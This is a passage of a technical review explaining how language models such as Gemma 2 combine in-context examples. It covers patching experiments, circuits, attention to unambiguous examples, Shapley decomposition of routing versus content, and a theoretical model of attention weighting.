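They tested the method by changing prompts in ways that should affect only one source of uncertainty. Flipping some of the labels, or including questions with two correct answers, should raise aleatoric uncertainty. Rewording the final question and inserting odd characters should raise epistemic uncertainty. They report that their method measured uncertainty more reliably than existing ones. In preliminary experiments on artificial data, they used an established method to separate the sources. The expected pattern was clear only in the larger models. In smaller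 ones, both kinds of uncertainty changed regardless of which one the prompt change targeted.

None of these changes creates a prompt whose examples fit two tasks equally well, and the method might misjudge such a prompt. In theory, the first term is an average over all the tasks possible under the model, but in practice Chung and colleagues use a single function vector. If the vector for the let/put prompt represents both copying and past tense, adding it back would leave the model's probability split between "swim" and "swam". The method would then count that bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, as though no further example could reduce it.

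## How later examples take in earlier ones

A function vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors from individual examples, but each of those vectors may already contain information from earlier examples. Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B combines examples in two steps. In the lower layers, the model adds information from earlier examples to its representations of later ones (contextualization). In the middle and upper layers, it collects task information from all the examples at the last position (aggregation).

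### Cutting links between positions

To find out which information the model needs, Bakalova and colleagues treated the prompt as a network. Every input, output and separator is a node, and a link runs from each node to the later nodes that can attend to it. They cut links by patching. To cut the link from "Moldova" to "Chisinau", for example, they ran the model on a prompt with random words in place of all the inputs and outputs, and recorded the keys and values. In the original run, they replaced the keys and values for "Moldova" with those recorded at the same position, but only when the position of "Chisinau" attended to it. All other positions still used the original keys and values. They did this in every layer and attention head at once.

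The random prompt kept the same tabs and line breaks, and each random word had as many tokens as the word it replaced. A cut link therefore still carries the information that the prompt is a list of pairs, but not what the pairs contain. Setting the attention to zero would remove both kinds of information.

They then cut all but a few links and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The smallest set they tried, the parallel circuit, has links from each input to its own output, from each output to the last position, and from the query input to the last position. It allows aggregation but no contextualization, because no information passes between examples.

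The table compares this circuit with the full model on 10-shot prompts. The last column shows the final set of links that Bakalova and colleagues selected for each task.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

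The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on copying, past tense and sports, and it is also the selected circuit for copying. It keeps less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. Adding links from each output to all later outputs restores most of the accuracy on capitalisation. The selected circuit for capitals adds links from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output.

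Other sets of links might work equally well. For capitals, adding links from inputs to all later inputs raised the parallel circuit's accuracy from 41% to 81%, and adding links from outputs to later inputs instead raised it to 82%. Bakalova and colleagues preferred the links between inputs because they create fewer paths and so make the circuit easier to interpret. The links in their circuits are therefore enough, but the full model may also use others.

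The larger Gemma 2 models also need contextualization for the capitalisation task. With the parallel circuit, the 9B model capitalised only 16% of words correctly and the 27B model 34%, while both full models scored 100%. On the capitals task, the parallel circuit came much closer to the full models, scoring 78% against 90% for the 9B model and 80% against 89% for the 27B model. The severe failure on capitals may therefore be specific to the 2B model.

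Contextualization also helped small transformers that Bakalova and colleagues trained from scratch on linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of 20 input numbers. Models trained with only the parallel links made much larger errors than full models, especially when they had few layers. Adding links between outputs removed all or nearly all of this difference.

### What the links carry

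Bakalova and colleagues next replaced the random words with more carefully chosen ones to see what information each link carries. In the capitals task, the links between inputs mainly convey that the inputs are countries. Swapping the earlier countries for other countries did little harm. When they were swapped for random words in 3-shot prompts, the selected circuit's accuracy fell from 79% to 58% if the swap affected the query input's representation, and to 70% if it affected the representations of the examples' outputs.

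Earlier examples could help the model interpret an ambiguous later one. "Georgia" can be a country, an American state or a woman's name. The country's capital is Tbilisi and the state's is Atlanta. After an example with "Moldova", the country is the more likely reading. If the model processed each example alone, it would have to interpret "Georgia" without that clue.

In the capitalisation task, the links between outputs mainly convey that the outputs begin with capital letters. In 3-shot prompts, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% when these links carried information from other capitalised words, and to 56% when they carried information from random words. A single capitalised output is weak evidence of the task, since the word may be a name or the start of a line. The full model capitalised only 39% of words correctly after one example, which suggests that it needs several capitalised outputs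 to recognise the task.

The links from the outputs to the last position carry the task. The model answered correctly about as often when these links carried information from other correct pairs, such as "Montenegro → Podgorica" in place of "Moldova → Chisinau", so the particular words didn't matter at this stage. The pairs did have to be correctly matched in most tasks, with sports as the exception.

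Evidence from a separate method also suggests that task information comes from the outputs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) replaced activations in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with averages from prompts for another task. When they did this at all the demonstration outputs in layer 8 of 28, the model capitalised a word instead of repeating it in 94% of cases. Replacing activations at only the inputs, or at only a single position, never had this effect. But the average success rate across 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and transfer failed even between two versions of a task that gave a word's length as "5" or "five". The outputs may have carried more information about the answer's format than about the operation, as Cheng and Zhang conclude.

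Bakalova and colleagues also traced the links to individual heads. They estimated how much each head's output affected the error and removed the least important heads in stages. Heads that connect examples to each other were mostly in the lower half of the model. The ten strongest function-vector heads for the capitals task were all in layers 12 to 17 of 26, and most moved information from the outputs to the last position. Aggregation therefore mostly uses examples that the model has already contextualized.

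### Seven ambiguous examples out of ten

On ordinary past-tense prompts, contextualization makes little difference, because every example points to the same task. It matters far more when some verbs, such as "let" and "put", don't change in the past tense. The table shows accuracy on 10-shot prompts with different numbers of these verbs. "Neighbour links" connect each input to the next input and each output to the next output. The last column keeps all links except those that involve the tabs and line breaks before the final tab.

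| Ambiguous examples | Full model | Parallel circuit | Parallel circuit with neighbour links | All links except earlier separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| 7 | 95% | 56% | 68% | 85% |

The full model still gets 95% right with seven ambiguous examples, while the parallel circuit drops to 56%. A model that averages its examples should show such a drop, whereas the full model comes much closer to the Bayesian result.

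Neighbour links recover only part of the loss. With 100 test prompts, some of the rise from 56% to 68% could be chance. Accuracy drops to 85% without the earlier separators, which suggests that they also matter here, though they hardly did on ordinary prompts. Bakalova and colleagues eventually reached 89.9% with a larger set of links. This set connects each output to all later outputs, each input to the next input, and inputs and outputs to the tabs of their own and later examples. It also connects each tab to its own output and to the next tab.

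The reason the tabs matter is unexplained, but the model's training suggests one. At every tab, the model predicts the next output from the examples so far, as it would if the prompt ended there. After several copied verbs, it may predict "make" as the output for "make". It could then use that prediction to detect that "made" departs from the pattern. This is a guess, because the experiment doesn't show what information the tabs carry.

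Most of the wrong answers were copies, such as "swim" for "swim". The ambiguous examples may have led the model to infer a copying task, or it may have inferred no task and copied as a fallback. When Bakalova and colleagues cut the links from the outputs to the last position in ordinary prompts, the model often repeated the query input or another word from the prompt.

Models cope less well with examples that contradict the task than with ambiguous ones. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as working out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. One demonstration used the wrong rule, for example multiplication instead of addition. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when there were seven correct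 demonstrations. When the wrong demonstration made Qwen3 4B change a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the wrong operation 81% of the time.

One rule fits every line of the past-tense prompts, but no single operation fits all the demonstrations in the arithmetic prompts. Even so, seven correct examples should outweigh one wrong one. Jiao and colleagues detected both rules in the models' early and middle layers, but a clear preference emerged only in the late layers. Contextualization therefore may not settle this kind of conflict before aggregation.

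### Reinterpreting the ambiguous examples or overriding them

Bakalova and colleagues considered two ways in which contextualization could rescue the past-tense task:

- Reinterpretation: ambiguous examples take in information from unambiguous ones, so that "let → let" comes to represent the past tense instead of copying.
- Override: unambiguous examples take in information from ambiguous ones, so that "make → made" has a stronger influence on the last position and outweighs the copied verbs.

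Both could happen at once. To find out which one the answer depends on, they started from the circuit that scored 90% and patched one type of example at a time. They replaced only the keys and values that the last position uses when it attends to the outputs. The replacements came from prompts whose examples were all ambiguous or all unambiguous, so they contained no information from the other type.

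| Examples replaced | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All-ambiguous prompts | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | All-unambiguous prompts | 94% |
| The three unambiguous ones | All-ambiguous prompts | 2% |
| The three unambiguous ones | All-unambiguous prompts | 46% |

If the answer depended on reinterpretation, accuracy should have dropped when the ambiguous examples were replaced with ones from all-ambiguous prompts, because verbs in those prompts never follow a pair like "make → made". Accuracy stayed at 90%. The 2% result is even stronger evidence against reinterpretation, because the seven ambiguous examples in that test kept everything they had taken in from the unambiguous ones. If they had come to represent the past tense, they should have preserved at least some of the accuracy.

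The 46% accuracy supports the override hypothesis more directly. Here the last position still had access to three genuine past-tense pairs, but they came from prompts without any ambiguous examples. Three pairs are normally enough, since the full model scores 96% on ordinary 3-shot prompts. Among seven copied verbs, they were enough only when the model had processed them together with those verbs. The 46% is also close to the 56% of the parallel circuit, in which no example takes in information from the others.

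A mismatch between activations from different prompts is unlikely to explain the drop, because replacing the ambiguous examples in the same way did no harm, and neither did swapping in other correct pairs on the ordinary tasks. A stronger objection is that an irregular verb stands out among copied verbs but not among ten irregular verbs, so the model may represent it differently in the two prompts without doing anything specifically to override the copies.

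The experiment also can't show how the override works, because it replaced keys and values together. The contextualized examples may attract more attention, or they may supply different information once the last position attends to them. Wang and colleagues later separated the two effects and found that the change in attention helped more consistently than the change in information.

If the override hypothesis is right, the order of the examples should matter, because a "make → made" at the start of a prompt can't be influenced by the copied verbs that follow. There are 120 ways to place seven ambiguous and three unambiguous examples, and in all but one, at least one unambiguous example follows an ambiguous one. Bakalova and colleagues averaged over random placements, so their results don't show whether the unfavourable orders are harder.

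The test covers one ambiguous task in one two-billion-parameter model. Its 100 items are enough to establish the drops to 46% and 2%, but not the difference between 90% and 94%. The rival task was copying, which the model tends to fall back on anyway, so the override might work differently if the rival were another translation task.

The broader finding that contextualization helps with ambiguous prompts has more support. Wang and colleagues tested six models on five ambiguous tasks, setting the attention between examples to zero instead of using random words. In 149 of 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and example placement, contextualization raised injection accuracy by at least five percentage points through either attention or the information in the values. However, they did not repeat the test that distinguishes reinterpretation from override.

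### Matching examples to the query input

A rival explanation gives the query input a larger role. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied sentence classification, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They propose three steps:

1. The model summarises each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
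2. It copies this summary into the label's position, which then represents both the sentence and the label.
3. At the end of the prompt, attention heads look for labels whose sentences resemble the query input, and copy them.

The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches meaning instead of identical words. Given a negative query review, the model would attend to other negative reviews and copy their label.

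To test the steps, Cho and colleagues set the relevant attention to zero in Llama 3 8B. The model scored 50.7% without demonstrations and 68.6% with four. Cutting the links from the labels to the final colon lowered the four-demonstration score to 58.3%, while cutting the same number of random links had almost no effect, so the model does use the label links. Almost half of the benefit of the demonstrations remained after the cut and must have reached the answer by other routes, which Cho and colleagues call bypass mechanisms.

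One bypass they propose resembles contextualization. A 4-shot prompt contains a 3-shot prompt, so the model has already made a prediction before it reaches the fourth label, and later positions could reuse that prediction. Cutting the links between these positions lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so this bypass seems to matter little for classification. They also found that the model represented a sentence better when more demonstrations came before it, which agrees with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that later inputs benefit from earlier ones.

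The two groups disagree about whether the last position selects examples that resemble the query input. Bakalova and colleagues tested this on the links from the outputs to the last position, replacing either the keys or the query vectors with ones from other prompts for the same task. If the model needed to find a matching example, this should have directed its attention to the wrong ones. Across five tasks and two prompt lengths, accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points. These prompts contained no ambiguous examples, so attention may still favour informative examples when some are uninformative.

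The type of task probably explains most of the disagreement. In sentiment classification, the correct label usually appears in the prompt, so the model can get the right answer by finding a similar review and copying its label. When the task is to name a country's capital and the query is Germany, copying an earlier answer would always be wrong, because no other country in the prompt has Berlin as its capital. The model has to infer the relation and apply it to the new input.

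The prompts and methods differed too. Cho and colleagues put the word "label" before each answer and found that information about a sentence passed through the token before its label. Bakalova and colleagues used a tab instead and found that a direct link from input to output was largely sufficient. Setting attention to zero can also do damage by hiding the prompt's layout. A drop in accuracy after cutting a link shows that the model uses it, while Bakalova and colleagues tested whether a set of links was enough by itself.

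In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) provide causal evidence that matching occurs in classification. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters short sentences in two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. An increase of 1 in this margin multiplies the odds of the correct label over the incorrect one by about 2.7. In one experiment with six examples, they replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, and the margin fell by 2.87. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. Patching only the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 drop.

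The keys at the labels thus reflect the class of the preceding sentence, and heads at the last position use them to find examples of the query input's class. To test whether the heads they had identified were sufficient, Gao and Gao kept 189 of Qwen3 4B's 1,152 heads active at the last position and replaced the output of the others with typical values. The margin was larger than in the intact model, whereas keeping 189 random heads made it smaller. This test covers only how the last position uses the labels, because the rest of the prompt ran normally. It also covers only two-class labelling, so it doesn't conflict with what Bakalova and colleagues found for capitals and past tenses.

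Even in this matching circuit, later examples take in information from earlier ones. In Qwen3 4B, 16 heads in the lower layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label and detect the repetition, which helps activate the heads that match and copy. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Disabling the 16 heads removed about half of the difference in the internal signal between prompts with and without repeated labels. In the other two models, disabling the equivalent heads also weakened the signal, but the effect on the answers was less clear, apparently because those heads also have other functions.

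## How attention picks out the informative examples

In a past-tense prompt where many lines repeat the verb unchanged, a line such as "make → made" may outweigh the others partly because it receives more attention. To measure this, Wang and colleagues averaged the function-vector heads' attention from the last position to each example.

### Attention to isolated examples

They first switched off contextualization, which isolated the examples from one another and from the query input. The last position could still attend to everything.

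On ordinary tasks, attention was mostly higher on later examples. In 5-shot prompts for naming a country's capital, Gemma 2 2B's function-vector heads gave the five examples 12%, 14%, 14%, 17% and 22% of their attention, from first to last. All six models gave the last example more than the first, although the difference was only three percentage points in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Ambiguous prompts produced a different pattern. The next table covers 5-shot prompts for converting simplified to traditional Chinese script, in which the second and fourth examples are unambiguous. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures and excludes attention to other parts of the prompt.

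| Model | 1st | 2nd (unambiguous) | 3rd | 4th (unambiguous) | 5th | Unambiguous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 21% | 13% | 23% | 15% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 22% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 21% | 10% | 20% | 9% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10% | 17% | 11% | 20% | 12% | 53% |

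If attention were spread equally, two examples out of five would get 40% of it. Five of the models gave each of the two unambiguous examples more attention than any ambiguous one. Gemma 2 27B showed almost no preference.

This difference between isolated examples is odd, because "堂 → 堂" is ambiguous only if another task also fits it, and nothing in the pair identifies that other task. A model can still detect that the input and output are the same, so the heads may simply be giving less attention to repeated words. That would be a sensible default, since a repeated word fits many tasks.

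### Swapping the keys

To test whether the keys caused the preference, Wang and colleagues recorded the query vector at the last position and kept it fixed while they replaced some of the keys. In one version, they gave the ambiguous examples keys from unambiguous ones, and in the other they did the reverse. The replacement keys came from examples of the same task with the same number of tokens, so every position in the prompt stayed the same.

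In both versions, attention depended on the keys. Keys from unambiguous examples received more attention, and removing the difference between them and the keys from ambiguous examples brought back the usual bias towards recent examples.

The two versions together are more convincing than one alone. Ambiguous examples gained attention when they received keys from another prompt. If any key from another prompt were a poor match for the recorded query vector, they should have lost attention, as the unambiguous examples did when they received ambiguous keys. The results cover all five ambiguous tasks, though only in Gemma 2 2B.

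### How contextualization sharpens the preference

Restoring contextualization made the preference for unambiguous examples much stronger. The next table shows where the function-vector heads attended in 10-shot past-tense prompts with seven ambiguous examples.

| Part of the prompt | Examples isolated | With contextualization |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd example (unambiguous) | 9% | 27% |
| 6th example (unambiguous) | 10% | 18% |
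| 9th example (unambiguous) | 13% | 16% |
| The seven ambiguous examples together | 54% | 34% |
| Everything else | 14% | 5% |

The three unambiguous examples received 32% of all attention when the examples were isolated and 61% with contextualization. Counting only attention to the ten examples, their share rose from 37% to 64%. Equal attention would have given them 30%, so the examples' own features added 7 points and contextualization added another 27. Most of the selection in these prompts therefore comes from contextualization.

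The attention ranking of the three examples also reversed. When examples were isolated, the ninth got the most attention, as the recency bias would suggest. With contextualization, the third got the most, although only two copied verbs came before it. One possible reason, which Wang and colleagues did not test, is that the third example is the first to break the pattern of copying, whereas two past-tense forms have already appeared before the ninth.

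On an ordinary task, naming the country a park is in, contextualization instead evened out attention, since no example was more informative than the others. When the ten examples were isolated, attention rose from 6% for the first to 10% for the last. With contextualization, all but the first received 7% or 8%.

Contextualization also changed the keys in the strongest function-vector head of Gemma 2 2B. The keys of ambiguous and unambiguous examples overlapped when the examples were isolated, but contextualization separated them into two groups and moved the unambiguous group closer to the query vectors. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional projection of one head's vectors, so it illustrates the change in attention but does not prove its cause.

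### The weights in the fitted sum

The function vector of a prompt is approximately a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples, and the fitted weights shift in the same direction. In the ambiguous tasks below, only the second and fourth of the five examples in each prompt were unambiguous. The table shows the sum of their weights for Gemma 2 2B, with three ordinary tasks for comparison.

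| Task | Examples isolated | With contextualization | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous past tense | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Ambiguous Chinese script | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Ambiguous English to Japanese | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Ambiguous English to French | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous capitalisation | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary past tense | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary country to capital | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
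| Ordinary person to sport | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

On the ambiguous past-tense task, the combined weight of "make → made" and its counterpart rose from 0.52 to 0.89. Not all of this increase is due to ambiguity, because the second and fourth examples also gained 0.19 on ordinary past-tense prompts, where they were no more informative than the others. On the ordinary tasks, contextualization moves weight away from the last example, and some of it goes to the second and fourth. Ambiguity seems to account for the rest, about half of the increase for past tense.

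These weights cannot be shares of attention, because they add up to slightly more than 1 and a few are negative (the last example in the ambiguous capitalisation task has a weight of −0.09). Vectors from examples of the same task resemble each other, so the fitting procedure can give more weight to one and less to another without changing their weighted sum much. Still, it is reassuring that two quite different measurements support the same conclusion.

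The ambiguous examples in the Japanese family contain no repeated words. The fitted weights still moved towards the unambiguous examples about as much as in the Chinese family, but attention remained more even than in the other four families at every prompt length. Repetition may therefore make ambiguous examples easier to discount, but the fitted weights suggest that selecting the unambiguous examples does not depend entirely on repetition.

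### Separating routing from content

Contextualization may help by changing the queries and keys (routing) or by changing the values (content). To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from either of two runs and the values from either run, then measured the injection accuracy of the function vectors from all four combinations.

In the table, 1 stands for contextualized and 0 for isolated. The accuracies are invented to show how the calculation works.

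| Queries and keys | Values | Symbol | Injection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Isolated | F(0,0) | 20% |
| Contextualized | Isolated | F(1,0) | 45% |
| Isolated | Contextualized | F(0,1) | 25% |
| Contextualized | Contextualized | F(1,1) | 60% |

The effect of routing depends on what else has changed. Contextualizing the queries and keys adds 25 points if the values are isolated and 35 points if they are contextualized. Neither figure has a better claim to be the effect of routing, so the method takes their average, which is known as a Shapley value:

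φ(routing) = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

φ(content) = ½ [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

Here routing contributes 30 points and content contributes 10, making up the total gain of 40 points, from 20% to 60%. The two contributions always add up to the total gain, even when the effects of routing and content depend on each other.

Wang and colleagues studied 180 configurations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and example placement. They counted a contribution as active if it was at least five percentage points.

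| Model | Routing only | Both | Content only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All six | 93 | 53 | 3 | 31 |

Routing was active in 146 of the 180 configurations and content in 56, but content was active without routing in only three. Contextualization mattered less on ordinary tasks, where routing was active in 37 of 90 configurations, content in 17, and neither in 48.

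The models differ more than the totals show. Content was active in 22 of the 30 configurations for Gemma 2 9B but in only one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about the same size. In the earlier attention figures, Gemma 2 27B hardly distinguished between isolated examples in the Chinese script task, yet routing was active in 27 of its 30 configurations. It may rely on context to select examples, while the other models rely partly on each example alone. Conversely, the two smallest Llama models had the strongest preferences among isolated examples and the most configurations in which contextualization had little effect. The preferences come from a single task at one prompt length, so this interpretation is tentative.

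The category "neither" includes cases where contextualization did harm as well as cases where it had no effect. The contribution of content was sometimes negative. Injection accuracy uses the best of many strengths for each vector, which can hide an effect that only changes the vector's length, so the comparison is mainly about the vector's direction.

To see how contextualized values affect that direction, Wang and colleagues kept the contextualized queries and keys, changed only the values, and averaged the function vectors for each task. The cosine similarity between the two averages ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98, or angles of about 41 to 11 degrees. On most ambiguous tasks, the contextualized values brought the vector closer to the average vector from prompts with only unambiguous examples. This shift did not reliably raise accuracy, and the reason remains unclear.

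### What directs the attention

Attention depends on the query vector at the last position as well as on the keys, and that vector can reflect both the examples and the query input. Wang and colleagues tested these two sources separately on contextualized prompts. In each test, they patched in the last position's query vector from an altered prompt and left the keys and values unchanged. One alteration replaced all the examples with examples of an unrelated task, and the other replaced only the query input.

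The results for one of the ambiguous tasks were as follows.

| Source of the query vector | Injection accuracy | Total attention to examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52% | 94% |
| Prompt with another query input | 39% | 77% |
| Prompt with examples of an unrelated task | 19% | 82% |

Replacing the examples lowered accuracy far more than changing the query input did, even though it reduced total attention to the examples slightly less. Accuracy fell further because a query vector from unrelated examples moved attention from the unambiguous examples to the ambiguous ones, whereas a different query input mostly reduced the heads' attention to the examples overall. The same contrast appeared on most of the ambiguous tasks.

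The exception was capitalisation, where changing the query input disturbed the selection more and reduced accuracy more. This is probably because the inputs alone show which examples are informative. A lower-case query input resembles the input of "indigo → Indigo" but not that of "Jupiter → Jupiter", so a head could select the unambiguous examples by attending to inputs similar to the query. In the past-tense task, similarity to the query doesn't separate informative examples from ambiguous ones, since "swim" is about as similar to "let" as to "make".

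This exception also answers the objection that replacing all the examples does more damage than replacing the query input simply because it changes many more tokens and so adds more noise. If that were the reason, it should have done more damage on capitalisation too.

Results varied across ordinary tasks. The query input mattered more for naming capitals, while the examples mattered more for forming the past tense. In some configurations, neither alteration clearly reduced accuracy or attention to the examples, which suggests that either source was enough on its own.

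Examples matter for a different reason in these tasks than in sentence classification. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" and found that intervening in only 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When the prediction changed from "foo" to "bar", these heads paid less attention to the "foo" labels and more to the "bar" labels. In their account, the queries and keys act as a learned measure of similarity. As in the other studies of classification, such matching works because the prompt contains the right label. When a model has to give the past tense of "swim", by contrast, the most helpful example is the one that identifies the task.

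### How specific the query vector must be

A model may not have to identify the task before it can select the examples that are most informative about it. An exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that the query vector used for this selection can be much less specific than a representation of the task.

Wang and colleagues kept the query input fixed and changed the mapping in the examples. For the past tense, this would give pairs like "make → make", "made → made" or "made → make", or verbs paired with the wrong past forms. Other versions combined words from the task with words from another task. As before, they recorded the query vector from the altered prompt and used it in the original prompt.

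For most tasks and prompt lengths, several of the wrong mappings worked about as well as the right one. Attention and injection accuracy were often within a few points of the original, and accuracy was occasionally higher. Examples of an unrelated task had hurt performance badly in the earlier test, so the query vector apparently needs to reflect roughly the right kind of words but not the exact relation between them. The keys can then mark the informative examples.

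Only the query vector came from the altered prompt. The original examples still supplied the keys and values that showed the correct mapping, so this result does not mean that a user could replace the examples in a prompt with wrong ones.

### Why swapping keys did nothing on ordinary prompts

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier result that swapping key or query vectors between ordinary prompts for the same task hardly changed accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues took that result to mean that the links from the outputs to the last position carry task information only through the value vectors, not through how the model distributes its attention.

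The results are compatible because the prompts differed. In an ordinary prompt for capitals, "Moldova → Chisinau" and "Tanzania → Dodoma" identify the task equally well, so if new keys move some attention from one to the other, the last position still receives the same task information. In a mixed prompt, "let → let" also fits copying, so moving attention to it from "make → made" gives the last position less useful information.

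The swaps also differed in the kinds of keys they exchanged. Keys from another ordinary prompt have the same general features as those they replace, so they may not have changed the distribution of attention much. In the test on ambiguous tasks, the experimenters deliberately exchanged keys between two types of example. A useful intermediate test would take both the original and the replacement keys from mixed prompts. Accuracy should hardly change if the unambiguous examples were in the same places in both prompts, but if they were in different places, attention should go to the wrong examples and accuracy should fall.

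In the experiment with seven ambiguous examples out of ten, accuracy fell to 46% when the three unambiguous examples had keys and values from all-unambiguous prompts. Routing may also explain this drop. The three examples did not stand out as exceptions in those prompts, so their keys may have attracted too little attention to outweigh seven copied verbs. Replacing only the keys would test this explanation.

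### A model in which ambiguous examples get no attention

Much of the theory of in-context learning assumes that attention goes to examples that resemble the query input. A common model uses linear regression and a simplified form of attention, with the prediction

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where x is the query input, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example *i*, and η is a constant. The product xᵢ · x measures similarity, so an example counts for more if its input resembles the query input. For a transformer with one layer of this kind, the rule is optimal. It does not describe a past-tense prompt well, because "make → made" is just as informative whether the query input is "swim" or "bake".

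Wang and colleagues therefore analysed a model with only two possible tasks, A and B. Each maps an input from a finite set to either 1 or −1, and an example is ambiguous if both tasks give the same output for its input. The model turns each example into a vector ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ), averages these vectors with attention weights aᵢ, and passes the result to a final function φ along with the query input:

prediction = φ(x, Σ aᵢ ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ))

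The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, as in ordinary attention. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus two penalties, one for long example vectors and one for a function φ that changes steeply with its input vector. The number of examples in a training prompt ranges from one to some maximum of at least two, with each number equally common.

Their theorem concerns any solution that minimises this total and predicts better than chance. It makes two claims:

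1. The vector of an unambiguous example depends only on the task, so "make → made" and "go → went" would have the same vector. The weighted average acts as a function vector.
2. In a mixed prompt, ambiguous examples get less attention than unambiguous ones.

The two penalties explain this. The model has to give opposite answers for tasks A and B on some query inputs, so either their vectors must be far apart or φ must be steep. Vectors of a given length are farthest apart when they point in opposite directions. If task A has the vector u, task B has −u, and φ moves in a straight line from one answer to the other.

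A prompt with only ambiguous examples is equally likely to come from either task, so the best prediction is halfway between the two answers. A single ambiguous example must therefore produce a vector that gives this halfway prediction, such as zero. If a prompt for task A has one unambiguous example with vector u and two ambiguous ones with vector zero, equal attention gives an average of (u + 0 + 0) / 3, and the prediction is much too close to halfway. The model can reach the full u only by giving all its attention to the unambiguous example. The proof therefore shows more than the theorem states, because it requires attention to the ambiguous examples to be exactly zero.

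This argument applies only when the two tasks give different answers for the query input. If both give the same answer, the examples don't affect the prediction, and the model can attend to the ambiguous ones. The second claim is therefore too broad, but this exception doesn't affect cases where the model has to choose between tasks.

Gemma 2 2B's function-vector heads still gave 34% of their attention to the seven ambiguous past-tense examples. This may do less harm than the theorem implies. If ambiguous examples contributed only zeros, they would shorten the function vector without changing its direction, and later layers might compensate. The theorem rules out this compensation by penalising a steep φ. Ambiguous examples that pointed towards copying would do more harm, because they would also change the vector's direction.

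The model also leaves out contextualization, since ψ processes each example separately. With only two possible tasks, the same examples are ambiguous in every prompt, so the model can learn which ones they are. A language model can perform far more tasks, and whether "let → let" is ambiguous depends on which of them are plausible in a given prompt. The other examples provide evidence about which tasks are plausible, which may be why most of the selection in Gemma 2 2B appeared only when the representation of each example could include information from the others.

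## What changes between 3, 5 and 10 examples

When every example points to the same task, most of the benefit comes from the first three examples. Bakalova and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B at five prompt lengths, with 100 test items per task.

| Task | 1 example | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 62% | 96% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Capitalisation | 39% | 97% | 80% | 98% | 99% |
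| Country to capital | 80% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| Person to sport | 89% | 86% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| Copying | 99% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 74% | 94% | 87% | 94% | 95% |

The average rises by 20 points from one example to three, but by less than two from three to ten. One example is nearly enough for copying, which the model tends to do anyway, and for sports, where the prompt only has to pair people with sports. Capitalisation gains the most from extra examples, because one capitalised word is weak evidence of a rule.

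Accuracy is lower with five examples than with three or seven on every task. With 100 items per task, the standard error is two points at a score of 96% and four points at 80%, so the small dips on past tense, capitals and sports could each be chance. The drop from 97% to 80% on capitalisation is too large to be chance. Across all five tasks, the model gave 31 wrong answers out of 500 with three examples, 66 with five and 31 with seven.

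Bakalova and colleagues do not explain the dip at five examples. It also appears in the parallel circuit, a stripped-down version of the model in which examples cannot exchange information. That version scored 84%, 70% and 88% on past tense with three, five and seven examples. The dip seems more likely to come from how the 5-shot prompts were drawn or run than from a real disadvantage of five examples. Results from the 9B and 27B models can't show which is right, because Bakalova and colleagues tested those models only with three and ten examples.

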